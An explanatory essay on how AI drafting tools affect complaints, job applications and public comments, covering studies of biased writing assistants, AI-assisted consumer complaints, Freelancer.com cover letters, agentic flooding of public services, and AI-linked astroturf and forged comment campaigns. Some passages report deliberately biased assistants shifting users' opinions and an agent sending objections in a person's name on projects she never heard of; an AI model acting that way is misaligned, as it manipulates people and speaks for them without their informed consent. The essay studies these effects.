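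Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues confirmed the effect in two further experiments with 2,582 people in total, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift, and that the suggestions changed opinions more than reading ready-made arguments did. One explanation is that people find a view more convincing when they have helped put it into words.

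For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analyzed logs from 1,291 sessions. The model's suggestions often appeared before people had worked out what they thought, so they judged its ideas and elaborated on them instead of coming up with their own. Topics the model suggested were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. The writers felt fully in control because they could have changed anything.

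All these assistants were deliberately one-sided, so the experiments show only what a biased tool can do. The topics were also matters of opinion. No suggestion will persuade the tenant that his damp wall is dry, but he may not have decided what he wants the landlord to do about it. After reading a confident demand for compensation, he might decide that he wants it. His letter would then match his preference, and an interviewer who asked him about it later would find nothing wrong, although the idea had come from the software.

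### Whether AI-drafted complaints succeed more often

If drafting AI only distorted what people want, one might expect it to hurt their chances. For financial complaints, it seems to help. Shin and Kim (2023), in *Large language models can enhance persuasion through linguistic feature alignment*, found in more than 820,000 CFPB complaints that those probably written with AI won relief more often. The published version of this work is *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* by Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), which covers 1,134,512 complaints. (Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief*, credit the finding to "Sang and Bae", but their reference list gives the paper by Shin, Kim and Shin, so this is the same study and not a second one.)

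Shin and colleagues ran the complaints through a commercial AI detector and compared those it rated at least 99% likely to involve AI with those it rated at most 5% likely. After ChatGPT's release, companies granted relief, either money or another remedy, in 49.3% of the first group and 39.9% of the second. This gap alone doesn't show that AI helped, because the people who used it may have had different problems or been more persistent.

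To deal with this, the researchers looked for factors that make people more likely to use AI but should not otherwise affect a company's decision. They chose two from the sender's zip code, the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. Using only the differences in AI use that these factors predict, they estimated that AI raises the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). As a check, they looked at 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT and found no sign that either factor predicted relief.

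The complaint study's detector might mistake unpolished English for AI writing. Liang (2026) reports in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact* that seven widely used detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native speakers. Such errors would be a serious problem here because the method relies on areas where many people speak other languages. But the study's detector flagged almost no complaints written before ChatGPT, so false alarms can't explain much of the result.

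The company a person complains about also matters. Wang and colleagues found that it was the strongest single predictor of the response in 176,942 complaints about bank accounts. Bank of America typically paid in 30% to 50% of cases, and Capital One generally in fewer than 15%. Shin and colleagues' main model accounts for the month, state, product and type of problem, but not the company. Their check on older complaints would probably have revealed a lasting difference between the banks used in different areas, but not one that arose after 2022.

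### Clearer facts or more persuasive wording

The higher success rate has two possible explanations. AI might help staff recognize valid claims that would have been unclear in a muddled letter, in which case more people get what they are owed. Or staff might be rewarding polished writing, in which case relief goes to people with better software.

Shin and colleagues ran three experiments in which ChatGPT edited the presentation of real complaints without changing the facts. Participants imagined handling the complaints and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to offer money. Editing raised the rating by 0.31 points among 301 members of the public and by 0.32 among 303 people who had worked in finance. In the third experiment, with 406 people and edited versions no longer than the originals, the rating rose by 0.17. The smaller increase suggests that length accounts for part of the effect,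 but this experiment also used different complaints and edited them only for clarity.

In a pilot study, participants rated old complaints that had won money only 0.53 points higher than ones that had not. Editing raised ratings by more than half that much in the first two experiments.

Shin and colleagues call this a presentation effect and link it to research on persuasion, in which people use polish as a shortcut for judging quality. But their experiments can't rule out the more favorable explanation. An edit for clarity makes a letter look more professional and also makes its facts easier to find. In the terms of the previous section, it can increase the information a busy reader can use even though it adds no facts. A better test would edit both strong and weak complaints. If clarity helps because it reveals the facts, strong complaints should gain and weak ones should gain little or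 even lose, since the gaps in them would be easier to see. If polish is doing the work, both should gain. (The same question arises when the reader is a model, which *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) examines for complaints to banks.)

Outside the experiments, AI may also have added facts. Wang and colleagues found that the number and size of the dollar amounts in a complaint helped predict whether it won money. A chatbot question such as "How much did they charge you?" could therefore improve someone's chances by making the complaint more informative, although the amounts may just indicate the kind of dispute that banks tend to refund.

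On Change.org, better writing did not lead to better results. Independent raters judged petitions clearly better written and more persuasive when their writers had access to the tool. But the share that received a comment within a month fell by 2.5 percentage points, a change small enough to be chance, and the share that reached ten signatures did not improve either. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the AI may have improved the wording without the substance, that readers may have suspected AI, or that writers may have felt less attached to their petitions and shared them less. Unlike people who see a petition, a company that receives a CFPB complaint has to respond, and better wording may help most where someone is already obliged to read the message and make a decision.

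### Help for people who find writing hard

The strongest argument for having AI draft messages is that the older system also distorted what people wanted, mostly for those with the least time, education or command of the language. The tenant's own two lines might have led to another visit from the painter. In India, people registered about 108,000 complaints a month with the National Consumer Helpline in 2023–24. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025), which describes a chatbot built to help them, reports that complaints frequently fail because people send them to the wrong authority or don't meet a legal requirement, often because they don't understand consumer law. A person in that position has a real grievance and knows what happened, but can't be expected to know which office handles it.

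Evidence from the United States suggests that people who struggle to get a hearing do use AI to write complaints. In the first months after ChatGPT's release, AI-written complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau were most common in areas where many residents speak a language other than English at home. Shin and colleagues also estimate that people who used AI would have been less likely than average to win relief without it. They conclude that AI works as an equalizer, and warn that a company that dismissed AI-written complaints would mostly be dismissing people who already struggled to be heard.

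Röttger and colleagues' results on how readers judged writers support this. When writers used AI, the odds that readers placed them in a higher education category were about five times as high, and the odds that readers took them for native English speakers were about four times as high. The changes were largest for the weakest writing. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed least confident gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained 2.6. This homogenization hides something true about the writers, but a landlord has no good reason to consider a tenant's schooling when deciding whether to fix a leak, and hiding it may protect the tenant from prejudice.

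Help with writing doesn't necessarily bring in people who would have stayed silent, though. On Change.org, the number of people starting petitions did not rise after the tool arrived, and people whose earlier petition had failed did no better once they had access to it. Most people who visit a petition website have already decided to act, so we can learn little from these results about a tenant who would never have written to his landlord. The complaint data don't resolve this either, because they don't show who would have complained without AI.

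### When drafting adds information and when it removes it

The same chatbot could have helped the tenant much more by asking him a few questions before writing. It could have asked when the damp came back, what was done about it last time, when he rang and what he was told, and what he wants done now. Only he knows the answers, and a different tenant would give different ones, so each answer makes the letter more informative about his case. The demand for compensation and the 14-day deadline could have appeared in a letter from anyone who typed something similar, so a reader learns almost nothing about him from them.

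Adding things the sender didn't know is not always a problem. If the chatbot cites the wrong law, the landlord can look it up, and if it cites the right one, the tenant gains something he was already entitled to. But the landlord can't look up whether the tenant wants compensation or how many times he wrote. Invented statements about the sender therefore do more damage than invented statements about the world, even though recipients spot the second kind more easily and complain about it most.

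The experiments suggest that the more a person supplies, the less the model changes. Röttger and colleagues had readers score 20 qualities out of 100. AI-assisted and unaided text differed by an average of 10.5 points when the model had only a number showing how far the writer agreed. A list of reasons barely reduced the difference, to 10.2. When the model had the writer's full paragraph, the difference fell to 6.0 points if the model was told to improve the paragraph and 4.8 if it was told to rewrite it. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who used the chatbot for facts or advice but did most of the writing themselves produced essays much like those of people with no AI, though again they had chosen to work that way.

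Bullet points may have helped so little because they leave the model to decide how strongly to put each reason and how to connect them. A drafting tool that asks questions would need to ask about both, and the wording of its questions would affect the answers. If the chatbot asks the tenant what he wants the landlord to do, he will probably say he wants the leak found. If it asks whether he would like to claim compensation, he may well say yes, and the landlord will receive much the same demand as before.

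## What the effort of writing used to reveal

The tenant spent less than a minute typing two lines to the chatbot. Writing a full page himself might have taken him an evening, and a landlord who received that page could have guessed before reading it that the damp bothered the tenant a good deal. Economists call such an act a *costly signal*, which is informative because only people with enough at stake, or enough ability, find it worth doing. Drafting AI removes most of the effort, so even a letter that describes the sender's wishes perfectly may tell the reader less about how much those wishes matter to the sender.

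### How inconvenience sorts people

The theory began with hiring. Spence's (1973) *Job Market Signaling* considers an employer who can't observe how productive applicants are but can see how much education they have. In its numerical example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2, whatever their education. Getting y units of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2, counting money, time and mental strain. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else.

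Less productive workers will skip the education if 1 > 2 − y*, and more productive workers will get it if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. At 1.5 units, for example, only the more productive workers get the education, so the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is true.

Now suppose that a technology cuts the cost of education to a tenth for everyone. Less productive workers can then get 1.5 units of education for 0.15 and earn an extra 1, so everyone gets educated and the employer can no longer use education to identify the more productive workers. The employer could tell them apart again by raising the requirement to somewhere between 10 and 20 units. Someone who reads letters can't solve the problem by asking for longer ones, because a chatbot writes ten pages almost as easily as one.

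Spence's example works only because education is easier for the people the employer wants to find. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, showed that a burden can also sort people when it is the same for everyone, as long as they have different amounts to gain. They studied how a government can direct aid to those who need it most when it can't observe need. If a payment is worth 100 to one applicant and 10 to another, a procedure that is as unpleasant for each of them as losing 11 will deter only the second. Nichols and Zeckhauser called such burdens *ordeals*, and suggested that the tedious paperwork in many welfare programs may serve this purpose.

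An ordeal is a pure loss to everyone who goes through it, so it is worthwhile only if it sorts people well. It sorts best when it is lightest for those with the greatest need. Nichols and Zeckhauser's example is a rule that health insurance pays only for hospital treatment. Most seriously ill people would want to be in a hospital anyway, while people with minor complaints would rather stay at home.

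### A bus route with 1,100 riders

Suppose a county plans to close a bus route. A hundred people rely on the bus to get to work, and each would put up to 10 units of effort into objecting. Another 1,000 ride it now and then, and each would put in up to 1 unit. If a letter takes 5 units of effort, the county receives 100 letters, all from people who rely on the bus. If a chatbot cuts the effort to 0.1 units, the county receives 1,100 letters, and only about 9% come from people who rely on the bus.

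In this example the sorting fails suddenly. The same hundred people write if the effort required is anywhere between 1 and 10, so making letters somewhat easier to write does no harm at first. Once the effort drops below 1, everyone writes. Real people have a range of stakes, so the sorting would decline more gradually.

The county can no longer tell who depends on the bus just from who wrote. But it now learns that another thousand people use the route and would like to keep it. The riders also spend less effort in total, 110 units instead of 500.

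Neither count is a good guide when people disagree. Suppose the thousand are taxpayers who would each save a little if the route closed. The two sides then have equal stakes in total, since 100 × 10 and 1,000 × 1 are both 1,000. If letters take a lot of effort to write, the county receives a hundred objections and no support for the closure, because people with small stakes don't write. If letters take little effort, the mail runs ten to one in favor of closing, because a small stake counts as much as a large one.

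An occasional rider can have a chatbot call the bus route "a lifeline" just as easily as someone who depends on it can. To tell them apart, the county would need details it could check, such as when a rider's shift starts.

### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

The best measurements of this kind of loss come from job applications on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers bid with a price and a cover letter. In April 2023 the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that generates a letter to match the job post. Employers could not see who had used it.

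In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) analyzed 5.8 million bids for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. They measured each letter's tailoring by how many distinctive words it shared with the job post. Before the button arrived, bids with letters one standard deviation more tailored were 17% more likely to win the job.

After the button launched, freelancers used it for 16.8% of the letters they sent, and the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private chats that employers start with applicants) fell by 52%. The paper's "correlation" is a regression coefficient that measures how much the chance of a callback rises as a letter becomes more tailored, after accounting for the freelancer's identity, reputation and price. The same coefficient for job offers fell to about zero.

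The button improved tailoring most for people who had previously sent generic letters, so letters became harder to tell apart. Employers also seem to have become more skeptical of letters in general. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the button and by 36% for letters written without it. Some freelancers who didn't use the button were probably using ChatGPT, but others may have lost credit for their own work because employers couldn't distinguish it from the software's. The change appeared within a month and was larger among employers who had recently hired on the site (51%) than among the rest (29%). Employers relied more on reputation, and its link with callbacks grew by 22%.

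The 52% drop is a large fraction of a small effect. Tailoring explained about 0.03% of the variation in callbacks before the button and 0.01% afterwards, so callbacks depended mostly on other things in both periods. The figure also comes from comparing the whole market before and after the launch, without an unaffected market as a control. Part of the drop may therefore be due to GPT-4, which came out five weeks before the button. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages, the share of jobs employers filled, or the share freelancers completed.

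In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on the same site between 2021 and 2024. They had an AI model score each cover letter on nine questions, such as whether the writer had clearly read the job post. Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher helped a freelancer get hired as much as lowering the price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Higher scores went with more time spent on the application, and freelancers who spent more time were more likely to complete the job. In the later data, the scores no longer predicted who would complete it. Among letters written with the site's AI writing button, higher scores went with less time spent.

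Galdin and Silbert modeled how this affects hiring, following Spence in assuming that more able freelancers find it easier to write a convincing application. They fitted the model to the data from before ChatGPT, then simulated a market in which writing reveals nothing about ability, so employers see only prices and facts such as a freelancer's track record. In the simulation, employers hired the top fifth of freelancers by ability 19% less often and the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, partly because more able freelancers tend to charge more and are hired less often when employers choose on price. The total benefit to employers and freelancers fell by only 1%.

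Those percentages describe a simulated market in which letters are worthless, while Cui and colleagues found that about half the link with callbacks survived in the real one. The two papers also differ on how well employers can manage without letters. Cui and colleagues suggest that the switch to reputation may explain why hiring held steady. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible facts about freelancers account for only about 3% of the variation in their ability. If that is right, employers switched to a much poorer guide to ability, and who got the work could have changed even though total hiring did not.

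### From ability to preference

Employers read cover letters to find out who can do the job, while legislators read mail to find out what people want and how much they want it. As Spence pointed out, a signal can be informative about one trait and useless for another. Programmers who understand a job find it easier to write about, but caring about a bus route only makes a letter about it more worth the effort, not easier to write. The effort of writing political mail therefore sorts people by what they stand to gain, as Nichols and Zeckhauser described, and the 19% and 14% figures can't be applied to it.

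The employers' behavior is more likely to carry over. They stopped relying on a feature of letters once software could produce it, and they may have discounted that feature even in letters people had written themselves. A congressional office that did this would give less weight to the letter about the van, which the woman spent an evening writing, because other people could produce similar letters in a minute.

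Losing effort as a signal matters less for complaints than for job applications. The average job on Freelancer.com drew about 50 bids and an employer picks one, so the employer has to tell applicants apart. A company that receives 50 valid complaints can settle all of them, and it can often check the facts in its own records. It needs to consider how much effort went into a complaint mainly when it can't check the claim or doesn't have time to. This may help explain why AI-written complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau led to relief more often, even though tailored cover letters were losing their value.

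Employers also find out whether they chose well by seeing whether the work gets done. Without that kind of feedback, readers may not become skeptical at all. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 people in the United States to judge the sender of an email in a hypothetical situation. People told that AI had generated the email thought less of the sender. People told nothing about AI judged the sender almost exactly as favorably as those who knew a person had written every word, although 46% of participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. Even when the researchers mentioned that AI might have been involved, participants remained too trusting.

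A legislator's staff, like the employers, see many letters on the same subject side by side. But they rarely learn how much a particular sender cared, and neither did Zhu and Molnar's participants. So it is hard to predict whether staff will discount AI-written letters too much or too little.

### How legislators responded when email made messages cheap

Political messages became cheap long before chatbots. Cluverius (2017) points out in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* that generating 10,000 emails now costs about the same as generating 100. Earlier theories held that legislators should respond to the volume of mail because a large volume was expensive to produce and so showed that constituents cared about the issue. In a survey of state legislators, Cluverius found that volume had no effect on their responses to more prominent issues and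 a negative effect on less prominent ones. He proposes that legislators now judge messages by trust instead of cost.

A survey can't establish how legislators vote, but a field experiment in Michigan offers limited evidence. *Writing Your Representatives*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that phone calls about a bill in the experiment made legislators 12 percentage points more likely to vote the way the callers wanted. Legislators received 22, 33 or 65 calls, and 65 had no more effect than 22. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference between the two, but it suggests that legislators respond to some calls and don't simply add them up.

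Actions that still take effort seem to keep their influence. *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest* (Gause, 2020) found that legislators were more likely to support the preferences of protesters than those of non-protesters. Gause's book *The Advantage of Disadvantage* (2022) reports that online protests are less effective than in-person protests.

Even before people used AI to write to legislators, much of the mail legislators received was no longer good evidence that the sender had made an effort. Most mail to Congress was already form emails. Staff could recognize these because hundreds were alike, so a letter in someone's own words stood out as the product of real effort. A drafting AI can give every supporter of a campaign a different letter with personal-sounding details, which could make even letters that seem personal unreliable evidence of effort.

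If legislators respond by relying more on trust, they will probably favor people and organizations they already know over constituents writing for the first time. The shift to reputation on Freelancer.com similarly favors established freelancers over newcomers.

### Surges in requests to public services

If the effort of writing used to hold people back, making writing easier should bring more requests. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) assembled the broadest collection of evidence on this, the same dataset that Local Government Lawyer reported on. They define *agentic flooding* as an AI-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public service that substantially strains the service. Their definition of an AI agent includes even an ordinary chatbot that can search the web.

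They used AI models to search for cases in 12 countries, with a person reviewing the results. Of 2,288 candidate services, they included those that met three conditions:

- There was a plausible, specific way for AI to make the request easier.
- Official statements or other good sources described a change in demand. Rising figures alone were not enough.
- A government body or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI.

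This left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions, and government officials had made the attribution in 58 of them. In 87% of cases, the main mechanism was the ease of producing text. People had a chatbot write something that sounded legally sophisticated and submitted it themselves. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%.

Some German social courts, which hear disputes over welfare benefits, attribute most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI. Some submissions exceeded 4,000 pages. According to Schmitz and colleagues, when money is at stake, claimants now challenge refusals more often because doing so has become easy, though there is no evidence that they are more likely to win.

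Schmitz and colleagues say their method can't support causal claims about AI's role or show how common flooding is. Only 25 of the cases have figures for request volume over time, and in some of those, volume was already rising before ChatGPT. Because a case counts only if someone blamed AI for the surge, the sample leaves out unexplained surges and can include some that were wrongly attributed to AI.

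They argue that AI is probably involved, since otherwise officials in many countries and services would all have made the same mistake independently. But officials read similar news stories about AI, which could easily lead them to the same wrong explanation. The argument is more convincing for the complexity of requests than for their number, because staff can see chatbot prose in a submission but can't see why more submissions are arriving. The dataset is therefore fairly good evidence that AI-written text now reaches many kinds of public service, but weak evidence of how much extra demand it creates.

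It also can't show who the extra senders are. In the bus example they had little at stake, but in a benefits office they could be people who are owed thousands and could never have written an appeal on their own. Success rates would help settle this. If appeals doubled and the same share succeeded, the effort of writing must have been keeping out valid claims, whereas if the share fell by half, almost all the new appeals would be weak. Some governments have already responded to surges by adding obstacles such as access limits, which makes sense only if the effort was mostly keeping out weak claims.

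### What effort measured besides strength of feeling

Critics of the old system can object that the effort of writing was never a very good measure of how strongly people felt. An evening spent writing is a small sacrifice for a retired lawyer but a large one for someone who works two jobs and finds formal English difficult. The bus example hid this problem because it relied on the assumption that a letter takes everyone the same effort.

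Suppose instead that half of the hundred people who rely on the bus work long shifts or struggle with writing, so a letter takes them 15 units of effort. Suppose also that a hundred of the occasional riders are retired and write easily, so a letter takes them only 0.5. For everyone else, a letter still takes 5. Without AI, the county now receives 150 letters, 50 from people who rely on the bus and 100 from retired people who would hardly miss it.

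When writing a letter took every rider 5 units of effort, the county could tell exactly who relied on the bus by seeing who had written, which gave it 0.44 bits of information per rider. When the effort varies between riders, that falls to 0.06 bits. Differences in free time and literacy therefore remove 87% of the information before anyone uses a chatbot, and easy AI drafting removes the rest. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how little information there may have been for AI to remove.

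The remaining information could still be useful. A third of the 150 letters come from people who rely on the bus, compared with one in eleven of all riders, so an official who phoned a few of the letter writers would find such people much faster than by phoning riders at random. But the county would receive nothing from the other 50 people who rely on the bus. AI would let them write, although their letters would be hard to pick out from the other 1,050.

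Research on ordeals has run into the same difficulty. *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting*, a study of a cash aid program in Indonesia, points out that an hour spent applying costs a rich person more money but may reduce a poor person's wellbeing more. An ordeal could therefore deter the people it was meant to select. Public feedback often has this problem. In the earlier example, the people who depend most on the van are elderly or ill, and the man who needs it for dialysis didn't write, but his sister did.

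A reader who knows how hard a letter was to write can consider that when judging how much the sender cares. A page of labored handwriting from someone who left school at fourteen is stronger evidence of concern than a fluent page from a lawyer. Legislators may do something similar with protests, since Gause found that they responded more to low-income and other disadvantaged protesters than to affluent ones. Drafting AI makes this harder with letters because it both reduces the sender's difficulty and hides it. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, the polish made writers seem better educated, so a thoughtful reader may no longer give their letters extra weight.

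People still put some effort into AI-written messages, and that effort may be informative. On Freelancer.com, people submitted more than three-quarters of the letters they generated with the AI button within a minute of clicking it. When a freelancer took about three minutes longer than they usually did, their chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, which is about two-thirds of the average chance for such letters. Cui and colleagues caution that the editing may not have caused the difference, because freelancers may take more care over jobs that suit them. But in that case, the care would itself be a signal that the job suits the freelancer. Employers can't see how long a freelancer spends on a letter, so they could only have noticed the care through the changes to the text.

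## Whether a message comes from the person named on it

A message is evidence of what a person wants only if that person had a part in sending it. Suppose the county planning to close the bus route receives four emails against the closure. Each is fluent and polite, gives a local name and address, and mentions the ride to work.

One letter is from a rider who told a chatbot what she wanted and sent what it wrote. Her letter may exaggerate or leave things out, as the tenant's did, but she decided to write. The county learns which side she is on and perhaps why.

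Another message came through a campaign by the bus drivers' union, which sent its supporters a link. A man who clicked it saw a finished letter with his name at the bottom and pressed send. The county learns that he opposes the closure and cared enough to click, but the reasons came from the union, even if its software words each supporter's letter differently.

An AI agent sent the email that names a retired teacher. Months ago she told it to object to any cut in local services, and she has never heard of this closure. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* mentions a real British service like this that lets people register an objection to housing projects and automatically sends it to every project under review. The email is good evidence of the teacher's general attitude but weaker evidence of her view on this route, which she might gladly give up if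 the money went to a clinic. If the agent knows nothing else about her, the data processing inequality implies that a hundred of its emails can't contain more information about what she wants than her one instruction did.

The last email is a forgery. Someone took a man's name and address from a marketing list and used them without his knowledge. If the forger picked names without regard to their owners' views, the email shows only that somebody thought the closure was worth fighting, and nothing about what the man wants.

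The county can't tell these emails apart by reading them, because they differ in what each named person saw and agreed to. Some cases fall in between. Someone who ticked a box to "support our campaign" in March may or may not think of a June letter with their name on it as theirs.

### The Southern California gas appliance rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, faced this problem in 2025. It had spent nearly two years on rules that would have charged manufacturers a fee on gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The district estimated that the rules would prevent almost 2,500 early deaths. Before the board voted in June, it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract no more than a handful of comments.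 The board rejected the rules seven to five.

The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for grassroots campaigns, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, but he did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

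Even if every email were genuine, the total would be a poor guide to public opinion. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its own database of advocates. At most, then, about 4% of them sent a message, and the emails give no information about residents the company never contacted.

It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that Clevinger has denied using it in this campaign, though he confirmed that CiviClick offers clients AI tools for personalizing messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, is highly skeptical of the denial. The agency told Planning Magazine that language patterns and metadata had made it suspicious, but it did not definitively conclude that AI had generated the comments.

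Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. The result would have been different if two members had voted the other way. But the board was also under pressure from elsewhere: Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents, and a federal prosecutor had warned that his office would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Nobody can establish how the board would have voted without the emails.

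### What five replies can establish

The direct evidence of forgery comes from a check by the agency's staff, who contacted 172 people named on the comments and asked whether they had sent the message or authorized someone else to send it. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent the message and three said they knew nothing about it. The agency's spokesperson told Takemura that five replies were too few "to draw a definitive conclusion" about the whole batch.

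Three of five people, or 60%, had not authorized their comments, but that figure leaves out the other 167 people contacted. The unauthorized share of everyone contacted would be 3 out of 172, or about 2%, if all 167 had approved their messages, and 170 out of 172, or about 99%, if none had.

The gap between these limits always equals the share of people who don't reply, which here is 97%, so the agency could have narrowed it only by getting a higher response rate. Writing to all 20,000 senders would not have helped if the same proportion had answered, because the agency would have received about 580 replies and still known nothing about the other 97%.

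There are good reasons to think the five were not typical of the rest. A person whose name someone has misused may reply out of alarm, or may mistake the agency's message for spam and ignore it. If a forger invented the contact details, there is nobody to reply. Even if the five were a random sample, three out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 95%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

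The same five answers could fit opposite conclusions, given fairly ordinary differences in reply rates. If a tenth of the 172 messages were unauthorized, 18% of the people whose names were misused replied, compared with about 1% of the genuine senders. If nine tenths were unauthorized, the figures would be about 2% and 12%.

The three denials could also be mistaken, since people may click through a campaign page and forget it. The published accounts don't explain how staff chose the 172. If they picked the most suspicious messages, the share of unauthorized messages among the rest would probably be lower.

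If the people contacted were representative of the whole batch, the number of genuine comments could be from about 230 to 19,650. Even 230 would have been an unusually large response for this agency, so the check can't show that real opposition was negligible.

Other clues are similarly ambiguous. The agency received several messages that appeared to come from different people but were sent from a single CiviClick address. A forger might do that, but so might a platform that forwards letters its users have approved. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency had drafted. Its sender had evidently not read it closely, but people who send campaign letters under their own names often don't read them closely either.

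Records of who saw and approved each message would be much better evidence. If they exist, CiviClick probably has them, and an official investigation could demand them. In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote around that time, and no result appears to have been published since. The agency is considering a secure comment portal.

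A similar dispute came up in North Carolina, where two county commissioners replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named on them had not sent them. Replying to a message can therefore expose a forgery. Members of Congress normally reply to constituents, but agencies often collect comments without answering each one.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people named on comments against air-quality rules said they had never sent them, which is stronger evidence of forgery than the three denials in Southern California. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a business group, the Bay Area Council, paid a software company that uses AI, and that the company sent at least 85 letters there. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the quarter when it campaigned against the rules, though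 the council would not say what the money was for. In August 2026, New Mexico's environment department changed its comment portal after reports of fraudulent comments in favor of a data center's air permits, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

### Forgery before modern AI

The largest known case of fake public comments came five years before ChatGPT. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging them for faster delivery. The commission received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

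About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign that the broadband industry funded, and 7.7 million came from one 19-year-old college student, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*. The attorney general could not trace the rest. Fake comments appeared on both sides of the issue. CircleID's *18 Million of the 22 Million Net Neutrality Comments Received by FCC* (2021) reports that the investigation also found half a million fake letters to Congress.

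The industry's campaign had hired lead generators, firms that collect people's details for marketers, often by offering prizes. These firms submitted comments in real people's names without their consent. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) puts their pay at more than $4 million, or roughly 50 cents per fake comment. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. Three of the firms agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and returned profits. A sponsor's sincere denial therefore doesn't show that the comments were genuine, because the sponsor may have paid to recruit willing supporters and unknowingly received forgeries.

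Checking names and addresses would not have caught most of these comments, because the people named on them existed. beSpacific's *Fake Comments* (2021) quotes the report's opening example, a comment in favor of repeal under the name of a man who had died seven years earlier. Checking a register of deaths would have exposed that comment, but not those in the names of living people.

Mass forgery therefore doesn't need a language model, but a model makes it harder to notice. In *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021), Farrell and Schneier argued that investigators detected the net neutrality scheme because it was relatively crude, and that AI was making it possible to produce large numbers of comments that seem genuine. A forger who can easily word every comment differently no longer leaves millions of near-copies for an investigator to find. The attorney general's figures also came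 from a multi-year investigation, which few agencies could repeat for each rule they propose.

### Many comments from a few people in Japan

The number of comments can overstate how many people commented, even when nobody uses a false name. Japan's government received 41,421 comments on its national energy plan in the winter of 2024–25, a record for such a plan, according to Japan Beyond Coal's *Cabinet approves 7th Strategic Energy Plan*. Almost a tenth of them, 3,940, came from 46 people. Most of those 3,940 comments opposed nuclear power, and the economy ministry believed the senders had used AI to produce many versions of the same opinion. The details about these senders come from *Massive public comment submission with generated AI* (2025), a web page with a machine translation of a Sankei newspaper report, so the exact wording of the ministry's view is uncertain.

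The 46 people sent an average of 86 comments each. If everyone else sent only one, the 46 made up about 0.1% of the participants but sent 9.5% of the comments. Their opinions may have been sincere. The ministry could still have corrected the count by grouping comments by sender, whether or not AI wrote them, but only because the 46 had evidently sent their comments in a way that let officials link them. If they had used 3,940 invented names, they would have been much harder to find.

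Grouping comments by sender is reasonable for a count, but an official looking for reasons should still read them all, since one person can make several different points. CNIC (2025), a Japanese anti-nuclear group, objected that the government was using its concern about mass and AI-written comments to revise the system and exclude public opinion. CNIC has an interest in the matter because it campaigns on the losing side of the energy plan, but the risk is real, since an agency could dismiss 41,000 comments by pointing to the 3,940.

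### Why detecting AI text answers the wrong question

Software that detects AI writing is a poor check for forged comments, because it tests how someone produced the text and not whether the named person agreed to send it. It would flag the tenant's chatbot letter, although he sent it himself, and miss most of the net neutrality forgeries.

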